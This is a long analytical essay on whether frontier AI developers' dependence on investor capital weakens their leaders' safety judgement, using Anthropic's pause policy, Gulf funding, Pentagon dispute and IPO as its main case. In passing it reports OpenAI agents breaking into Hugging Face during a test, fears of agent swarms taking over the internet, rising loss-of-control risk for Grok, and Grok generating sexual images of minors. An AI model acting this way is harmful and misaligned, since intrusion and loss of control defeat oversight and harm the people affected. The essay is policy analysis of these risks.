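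Enthusiasm can backfire, even in a pitch. National Mortgage Professional's *Entrepreneurs Should Emphasize Expertise Over Enthusiasm* describes a study in which 1,811 potential investors watched videos from Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. In a second study, an actor gave the same pitch with and without enthusiasm. Dong Liu, one of the researchers, said that when people suspect a presenter of trying to manage their impressions, "they really doubt the value of your presentation". This is hard to reconcile with Hu and Ma's results. Perhaps people reward enthusiasm that seems sincere and punish it when it looks like an act.

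Customers may care about safety more than investors do. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares AI with cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, and argues that companies can innovate at scale only if users, partners and regulators trust their systems. It describes an opportunity for founders who build safeguards. The comparison fits companies that sell protection better than it fits frontier developers, which have to pay for safety as well as advertise it. But a bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures, and the researchers who can build one probably know a lot about how models fail. Investors who like strong technical backgrounds would then favour some of the people best able to notice danger. Anthropic, which has promoted itself on both research and caution, has had little trouble raising money.

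Investors can also reward candour. A founder who needs money every year has to keep returning to the same investors, and an investor who discovers one hidden problem will wonder about others. Suppliers and lenders have to believe a company's revenue forecasts for years ahead before they commit to compute on the scale of Anthropic's contracts. They may be more easily convinced by a developer that admits its mistakes early than by one that never seems to make any.

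This is a good reason to doubt that fundraising skill and safety judgement are simply opposed, but investors and customers mostly reward the kinds of care they can see and benefit from. A bank finds out fairly quickly if a model gets its accounts wrong, but it may never learn that the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Investors want to hear bad news about revenue, but may be less keen on a warning that would delay the next product. A founder could build an excellent reputation with both over many years and never have to show whether they would stop selling a profitable model because it was dangerous.

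## Anthropic as a test of whether safety and fundraising conflict

Anthropic is the hardest case for the view that the qualities that win capital work against safety judgement. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with former employees, reports that the founders left mainly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought those leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Some interviewees said that personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, and its record share sale in November raised even more.

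### Why worry about AI may have helped to raise money

Some of Anthropic's first backers had unusual reasons to favor founders who worried about AI's dangers. They included Estonian technology entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. All three were prominent funders of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good. Many of its followers rank AI among the most neglected dangers to humanity.

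Worry about AI also helped Anthropic hire. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and researchers who join for the mission may build models that customers will pay for. Later investors could then back the company for its revenue without caring about safety.

Other cautious founders couldn't easily copy this. Few people are both very rich and very worried about AI, and few founders had a record like Dario Amodei's. He had helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026). An equally worried founder without that record might have raised nothing and remained unknown.

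### How much one success can prove

The earlier model, in which a company picks the best fundraiser from 100 candidates, gives a rough idea of how much evidence one case provides. Suppose five frontier developers each choose a leader this way, independently. If the correlation between fundraising skill and safety judgement is −0.2, the chance that at least one of the five leaders scores a standard deviation or more above average on safety judgement is about 28 percent. If the traits are unrelated, the chance is about 58 percent. Finding one such leader would therefore favour no conflict over a mild one by only about two to one. It would be much stronger evidence against a severe conflict, since at a correlation of −0.8 the chance is practically zero.

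This calculation also assumes that Amodei has unusually good safety judgement, which his critics dispute. A person can be sincerely frightened of AI without being willing to make sacrifices to reduce the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If they are right, Anthropic's success is weak evidence about whether good safety judgement attracts capital.

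### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders have always had to explain why they build a technology they fear. In July 2023, Amodei gave a US Senate subcommittee three reasons: the benefits could be profound, giving up the technology would hand it to America's adversaries, and the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI.

Anthropic calls its broader strategy a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes it as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. Rivals would then copy Anthropic's safeguards to keep customers and staff, and governments could turn the common practice into law. But rivals have little reason to copy a company that has fallen behind, so the strategy depends on Anthropic staying at the frontier, which requires compute capital.

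In February 2026 the company published an assessment of its strategy. Its main example was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies had since installed filters to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the EU had begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic was assessing its own strategy, and governments might have acted anyway after ChatGPT made AI a political subject. Still, how quickly the two rivals followed suggests that Anthropic had some influence.

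The same influence could work in reverse if competitors treat any retreat by Anthropic as permission for their own. Critics in the technology industry complain instead that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back smaller competitors. When Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company was trying to "lock in its own dominance". Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist who hasn't invested in Anthropic, called its approach the most aggressive attempt at regulatory capture he had ever seen. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that Anthropic funds, thinks most such critics are jealous.

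More seriously, the strategy can justify nearly any deal. If Anthropic makes AI safer by being at the frontier, anything that keeps it there counts as a contribution to safety, including raising more money, releasing models faster and building larger clusters.

### Where the founders held out

The founders still run Anthropic, and a special voting share now protects them. Investors have not replaced the founders, but the founders may have changed.

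Investors' complaints are more informative. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile by the technology publication The Information, reports that several investors felt they had almost no influence over Amodei. One compared him to a religious leader. When a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's promise for drug discovery, Amodei immediately refused because he thought the stakes were existential. The company later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with images including a row of gravestones. Before investing, a Silicon Valley investor noted the unusual risk that Amodei might not really care about making money, but invested anyway. Investors evidently don't always screen out such founders, at least when the company is growing so fast.

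In February 2026 Anthropic rejected terms that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, because they would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Some existing investors complained that Amodei wouldn't listen to experienced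 technology executives about the conflict.

The refusal is the best evidence that the founders will give something up. Anthropic alone bore the cost, and it couldn't know how large that cost would be. In the end the company could afford it. *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by late September Anthropic's annual revenue rate was on course to pass $100 billion, more than ten times the figure a year earlier. The refusal may also have helped with staff and customers who admired it.

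Amodei's call to slow down came at an awkward time for raising money. Anthropic (2026) had submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus on 1 June, and some of the fund managers it would have to persuade wanted Amodei to stop dwelling on existential risk. On 12 September he published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

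ABC News described this as announcing a slowdown, but Amodei committed Anthropic to much less than that. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
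3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the proposal is a weak test of what he would sacrifice. The proposal still carried some risk for the share sale, but investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had expected.

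### Money from the Gulf

The clearest sign that the need for compute capital changed Anthropic's conduct is a July 2025 memo, which Wired published, in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The year before, CNBC had reported that Anthropic ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds.

Amodei admitted that investment from the Gulf would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it. He argued that the region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because that would give authoritarian governments power over the technology, and he wanted purely financial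 investment.

Amodei also saw how even a passive investor could gain influence. If Anthropic hoped for more money in later rounds, he wrote, the investors would have some soft power, and the company would find it harder to refuse other requests. The passage illustrates resource dependence as Pfeffer and Salancik describe it. Amodei proposed taking what money he could get without such concessions and refusing if the investors asked for more. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September.

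### The end of the promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its ability to comply with safety procedures.

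The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now sets public safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts review in some circumstances.

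Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But longer studies hadn't established that the risk was high, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Slow governments.** The company had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to act. Politicians had instead put competitiveness and growth first.
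- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Company representatives talked more about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider.

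Competition seems to have been the most important reason. Unclear tests are a good argument for rewriting the thresholds. But the old policy called for a pause when nobody could build a safeguard, so the difficulty of building one can't explain why Anthropic should continue. The company also needs the usual argument that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful developer.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now considered no AI company's safety commitments worth anything and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Anthropic had already said that it always meant the policy to change as AI did. It lists four versions between February and May 2026, as many as in the previous two and a half years. Some of those revisions may be improvements, but a policy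 that changes every month or so can't reassure people much about what the company will do next year.

No published evidence suggests that investors asked for the change, but they might not have needed to. Anthropic raised its $65 billion three months later, and investors in that round would presumably have wanted to know whether the company might stop work on its next product.

### New staff and departures

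A company's values can change even if its leaders' values don't, because new people join and others leave. The Information reported that Anthropic had more than 3,000 staff in August 2026, and Nolan reported more than 5,000 in November, though the two publications may have counted differently. Executives had said they didn't plan to expand the staff greatly, because they expected Claude to take on more of the work and didn't want to lay people off later.

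Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A recruit in 2026 could want a job there for the pay, prestige or shares, whereas someone who joined in 2021 took a job at an unproven company with an unusual mission. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of building AI systems "that put safety and humans at the center".

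Some worried employees have also left. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The State of AI reports. Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared days later, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The resignation may have hastened the essay, although Amodei doesn't mention Coxon among his reasons.

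Two resignations are a tiny share of thousands of staff, and every large AI developer has had people resign. The resignations would mean more if safety researchers were leaving at a higher rate than their colleagues, but Anthropic hasn't published figures that show whether they are. If safety researchers are leaving at a higher rate, the remaining staff would become less worried about safety on average, even if nobody changed their mind.

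### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, using its reputation for safety to court investors, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

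The signatories disagree about a great deal. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares lead organisations that campaign against the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, champions faster technological progress. Others include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signatories have a commercial interest. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

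They single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. They don't claim that it is more dangerous than its rivals, and they accept in their introduction that the rivals are racing too. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced in a long public post. The charge about self-improving AI has better support. In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later Anthropic published its prospectus. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the core of the business plan was having AI build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if that failed.

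Anthropic explains its decision to build the technology as part of a "race to the top", and says that declining to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. This is a better defense against the charge of hypocrisy than against the charge of recklessness, because a company can have a consistent reason for taking a risk that is still too large.

### What the listing changed

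The final sums were larger than first reported because the banks handling the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic (2026) put the public offering at about $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares that carry almost no votes. Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees, more than four-fifths of the $141 billion that, by Mowshowitz's count, it had raised until then.

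The new money should make Anthropic less dependent on investors in the short run. Together with the $131 billion the company already had, it would cover the first year of compute and other obligations more than three times over, even without any revenue. But it covers little more than a quarter of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has promised in total. If revenue is lower than expected, the company will have to ask investors for more.

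Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, about a third above the offer price, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. Within ten days, by 28 November, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, had warned in August that the cost of chips and data centres gives investors enormous power, because a company has to keep them happy to go on raising money. He asked what would happen once the share price fell.

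Public shareholders can't outvote the founders. A falling share price could still put pressure on the founders, because employees who own shares might leave and lenders might ask for better terms. They also have a personal motive to keep the price high. ABC News reported that, at the price the company had expected, each founder would keep shares worth more than $17 billion after selling about $250 million. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens this motive, but they would still want the shares to be worth a lot when they give them away. The chip and cloud companies that bought shares would now lose as both suppliers and owners if Anthropic slowed down.

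Listing also required Anthropic to warn investors about its dangers. Anthropic devoted about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. Nolan thought these might be the wildest disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Companies can be sued for failing to warn investors of a known risk, so the warnings are weak evidence of Anthropic's values either way. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

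### Values, beliefs or circumstances

Amodei's stated values have changed little. He told senators in 2023 that AI could be enormously beneficial and a threat to humanity, and he wrote the same in 2026. Berkowitz also says he has been consistent for years. Altman's warnings softened over a similar period, so the need for capital doesn't affect every leader's public statements in the same way.

Anthropic's beliefs about competitors probably changed less than its explanations suggest. The founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, so they can't have been surprised in 2026 that a rival wouldn't wait for them. They seem to have misjudged how much governments would help. Anthropic says it had expected since 2023 that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them.

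The promise to pause also became harder to keep. In 2023 it required almost no sacrifice, because no model was close to the dangerous levels. By 2026 the models were approaching them, and keeping the promise might have meant giving up the lead in a business with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Amodei supports a slowdown now, though he thought one made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, so a delay would have gained little.

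Most of Anthropic's choices fit the rule that it makes sacrifices for safety or principle unless they threaten its place at the frontier of AI development.

| Choice | Did the more cautious option threaten its place at the frontier? | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf investment, 2025 | Yes, in Amodei's view | Sought the money |
| The Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Probably not | Refused them |
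| Promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Yes | Dropped it |
| Outside evaluators, September 2026 | No | Committed to them alone |
| Slower progress, September 2026 | Only if rivals didn't slow down too | Called for everyone to do it |

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped its promise to pause in the same month, under the same leaders. The rule explains both decisions. It would be hard to explain both by saying that capital controlled the leaders, or that it had no influence on them. The rule follows from the race to the top, which the founders believed in before they had raised much money. On this reading, their values didn't have to change. Their plan included the need for capital from the start, and that need grew as frontier development became more expensive.

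The 2023 promise is the one part of the record that doesn't fit, since Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by keeping it. Perhaps the founders meant it and later adapted, or perhaps they never expected to have to keep it. Their private messages from 2023 might settle the question, as OpenAI's early emails settled some others, but no lawsuit has made the founders' messages public. The outside evaluators could provide a new test. If they conclude that a model isn't safe enough while OpenAI or Google is about to release a better one, Anthropic will have to choose between following their advice and keeping its place at the frontier.

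## Developers with other sources of money

OpenAI and Anthropic both needed outside investors, so their histories can't show how a frontier developer behaves without them. Google DeepMind and Meta spend the profits of very large businesses, Elon Musk was already one of the richest people in the world when he started xAI, and a hedge fund paid for the early work of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If the need for outside capital determines who leads and how carefully a company acts, these developers should differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in some consistent way.

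### Parents with profits

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it after Google bought it in 2014. He later shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He resembles the kind of leader that the search for capital supposedly pushes aside. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which summarizes the journalist Kevin Roose's view of the industry, reports that Hassabis expected modern AI to come from a laboratory governed by scientists and global leaders that would show its work to the public only after solving the big problems.

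Funding from Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not keep Demis Hassabis out of the AI race. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Google's next flagship model was months late and that several leading researchers had left. Alphabet gives a more positive account, which could also be true. In *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), Hassabis says that artificial general intelligence is "close at hand" and that stepping back will let him focus on its broader development.

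Either way, a scientist who often warns about AI left daily management without any outside investor asking for it. His successor had been building models rather than raising money. A laboratory with a rich parent company seems to need a leader who can deliver competitive products. That skill is different from fundraising, but it is no closer to good judgement about safety.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Nolan reports that Dean thinks being outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. So a developer funded by a parent company's profits also faces financial expectations. But Discovery Loop still gets money from Alphabet, a founding investor that will also supply its computing.

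Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of its shareholder votes, and the company pays for AI out of its advertising profits. In 2025 Meta spent about $14 billion on a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Zuckerberg put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had clashed with its leadership over the direction of research and was leaving by that November, Axios reported. LeCun has long dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe, so this was not a case of a cautious leader losing out. Still, Meta chose an entrepreneur known for building a business, even though it didn't need investors' money.

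### Founders with fortunes

Musk founded xAI, so nobody had to choose him to run it. The company registered as an ordinary business in Nevada in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation a month later. It ended that status in May 2024 but kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month it gave up the status. There is no direct evidence that investors wanted the change, though the timing might suggest it. Musk may simply have preferred fewer obligations.

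Musk is one of the world's richest people, but his own fortune and companies were not enough to fund xAI, and he turned to outside investors within about a year of starting it. Those investors had no realistic chance of replacing him. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion, and then sold shares to the public in June. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI (MITSMR Middle East, *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*).

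DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, trained as an engineer and made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. High-Flyer already owned thousands of AI chips when Liang started DeepSeek in 2023, so he could begin without pitching to investors. In a 2024 interview he said that the company's problem was American restrictions on chip exports and had never been money. This complicates the argument that the need for capital favors leaders who are good at raising it. If the scarcest resource is a chip that money can't legally buy, resource dependence theory would predict that power goes to whoever can obtain chips, perhaps someone with good government connections.

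In April 2026 DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the public leaderboard that the Future of Life Institute used to choose companies, though it released a new model soon afterwards. The company has published no safety framework, and the institute found no public strategy for extreme risks. Liang's freedom from investors gave him the chance to be unusually careful, but he has not said publicly that he has used it that way.

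### Researchers who raised billions

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI in 2024 and started their own companies. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence soon raised more than $1 billion and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its first chief executive, the entrepreneur and investor Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over the job. Murati, an engineer and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion in the first funding round of her company, Thinking Machines Lab.

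Investors gave both founders large sums before either had a product, apparently because of what they had done at OpenAI. So technical reputation can win capital, and a researcher doesn't necessarily have to hand the company to a professional dealmaker. But these sums are small compared with what frontier developers spend. Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026. In late 2025 neither start-up was selling a frontier model of its own, and Axios suggested that the giants could acquire promising companies that lacked enough resources.

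The first premise, that a company can't reach the frontier without outsiders' capital, is therefore too broad. A company with a huge, profitable business can fund itself. Others can start with a fortune or a famous name, but they seem to need outside capital or a rich owner to stay at the frontier. Someone still has to approve the spending, whether a venture capitalist or an executive like Pichai.

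### What the safety ratings measure

The institute's index is the broadest regular comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Its July 2026 edition covers nine developers and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Researchers at the institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they each knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

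The earlier scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Neither edition covers Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, because the institute focuses on companies that have released highly capable models.

| Developer | Main source of money | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 2.31 | 2.28 |
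| Google DeepMind | Parent's profits | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Its own profits | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (China) | Outside investors | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Parent's profits | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Musk, his companies and outside investors | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek (China) | A hedge fund, at first | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France) | Outside investors | – | 0.33 |

The best and worst scores in July both belong to companies that depend on investors' money. The four companies in that group average 1.54, while the three that rely on profits average 1.40. If xAI counts as investor-funded, which is defensible given how much it raised, the first group's average falls to 1.36, below that of the second. Because the order depends on how one company is classified, the comparison is weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

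xAI and DeepSeek, whose founders had fortunes, are both in the bottom three of the nine companies. This seems like a pattern, but it could be chance. Two companies picked at random would both be in the bottom three one time in 12. The companies could also be grouped in many other ways, such as by country, age or the founder's profession, and some of those groupings would produce an equally striking pattern by luck.

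Studying more companies wouldn't fully isolate the effect of funding, because companies with different sources of money also differ in other ways. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that such models did worst in a new comparison of how AI systems behave when acting on their own. Three of those four companies are also Chinese, and the institute notes that China relies more on regulation and less on the voluntary public documents that Western companies produce.

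The index also rewards disclosure. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The institute can't verify most of what companies say, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A developer that did excellent safety work in secret would therefore get a bad grade.

One indicator gives credit for legal structures that put a mission above profit, which makes it particularly unhelpful for judging whether investors make companies less safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have such structures partly because they feared what outside capital might do to them, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta are each listed only as a "for-profit company". The comparison therefore favours investor-funded companies that have tried to restrain their investors, whether or not the restraints work. Leaving out the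 whole governance area and averaging the other letter grades cuts Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind from 0.65 to about 0.5, but the top three stay in the same order.

Changes in one company's score are only slightly easier to interpret than differences between companies. xAI's score nearly halved in the six months in which SpaceX bought it. In the same period, reports emerged of its Grok model producing sexual images of real people, including minors, the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Any of these could have lowered the score. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. In its framework, the company sets numerical thresholds for a few risks and promises to shut a system down completely if necessary, but reviewers said nothing in the framework ties release decisions to crossing those thresholds.

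Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports consistently low risk for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, and a sharp rise in the risk of losing control of Grok. DeepSeek does better than in the index, as its cyber, biological and chemical risks rose early but then declined. Testing a model's behaviour measures risk more directly than reviewing a company's paperwork, but it doesn't show whether a leader would delay a release.

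The Future of Life Institute counted the papers on extreme risks that AI developers published between 2023 and May 2026. Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28 and Meta nine, while xAI and DeepSeek published none. The count doesn't adjust for quality or company size, but the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is hard to attribute to their source of money, because advertising profits fund both. DeepMind's founders were worried about advanced AI before Google bought the company, and this may matter more than who funds it now.

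### Do falling costs remove the need for capital?

If AI becomes cheap enough to develop, companies won't need leaders who can raise money. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is weaker evidence for this than it seemed. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, but said in its technical report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The estimate also used an assumed rental price for chips, which is very different from the cost of buying a cluster.

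Cheaper AI has most helped the companies trailing the leaders. *AI in 2025*, a review by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that good open-weight models soundly beat the best models of a year or two earlier, and that the number of developers at or near the frontier was growing. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were the three companies taking turns in the lead, and training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The rapid fall in price that Roodman estimated applies to a fixed level of performance, while performance at the frontier keeps rising.

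A new method could still let a small laboratory overtake a large one, and Safe Superintelligence is in effect a bet on that. But the large laboratories would probably learn of it quickly, through publications or by hiring people who knew it, and could then run it on far more chips. To stay ahead, the small laboratory would have to keep the method secret or invent something else. Falling costs would weaken the argument about capital at the frontier only if extra computing stopped producing better models. Developers that have signed contracts into the 2040s are clearly betting that it will keep producing them.

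A stronger version of the objection is that some of the danger may come from models behind the frontier. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, with some runs costing under $50. A model with that ability is dangerous in careless hands even if a better one exists. Once a developer that spends less can match it, the safety judgement of people who never had to raise $10 billion matters too. Most of the developers that spend less have poor ratings, so making capital less important wouldn't by itself put careful people in charge of powerful models.

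### Do researchers hold the power?

Leaders may need to please researchers more than investors. A venture capitalist's early 2025 Brookings essay, which recommended focusing more on researchers, cites a technologist's guess that about 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers were receiving $5 million or more a year. A company can't replace such people quickly, so on this view a leader survives by attracting them, which then brings in money.

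Scarce expertise can attract capital and affect who leads a developer. Sutskever and Murati used theirs to raise money, and OpenAI's staff brought back Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave. The departures from Google in 2026 also seem to have mattered. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Hassabis gave up his post soon after. Google's late model may have mattered more, but losing the people who build models can cause such delays.

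But these researchers also went where the compute was. Shazeer and Jumper joined two of the best-funded developers in the world, and Dean's group arranged for Alphabet to supply its computing. Leaders need both good researchers and a computing cluster to train a frontier model, and having one makes the other easier to get. This may be why it is so hard to tell whether Altman's or Amodei's position comes from investors or from staff.

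The essay concedes that leaders control the budgets, that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that companies replace those who resign, often with people who have similar ideas. It mentions resistance to military contracts as a sign of researchers' power. But the Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use. Reviewers noted dissent among Google DeepMind's employees over military contracts, along with complaints of retaliation. The dissent may have influenced the terms of the contracts, but it didn't stop Google from doing military work.

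Researchers' power would not necessarily favour safety either. The essay argues that they care more than executives about the ethics of their work and have less reason to maximise the share price. But many are paid largely in shares. More importantly, the researchers a company most needs to keep are those who make its models more capable. Researchers who are very good at finding reasons to delay a model may be just as rare, but rivals are less likely to offer them $5 million to leave. If AI systems take over more of the research, even the scarcest model builders will lose bargaining power to whoever can pay for the compute.

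## Lessons from biotech, semiconductors and aerospace

There are too few frontier AI developers, and their history is too short, to show whether the need for capital puts the wrong people in charge. Biotech, semiconductors and aerospace also need enormous sums, and they have decades of history. The three industries differ greatly in who can stop a dangerous product from reaching the public.

| Industry | Capital for one major product | Who tends to lead | Who outside the company can block an unsafe product |
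|---|---|---|---|
| Biotech | Roughly $1–3 billion for a new drug, including the cost of failures | Scientists, doctors and managers from larger drug companies | A drug regulator, before sale |
| Semiconductors | $20 billion or more for a leading-edge factory | Mostly engineers | Usually no regulator, though large customers can refuse to buy |
| Aerospace | $10 billion or more for a new airliner | Engineers, lawyers and general managers | An aviation regulator, before passengers fly |

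### How drug approval separates money from safety

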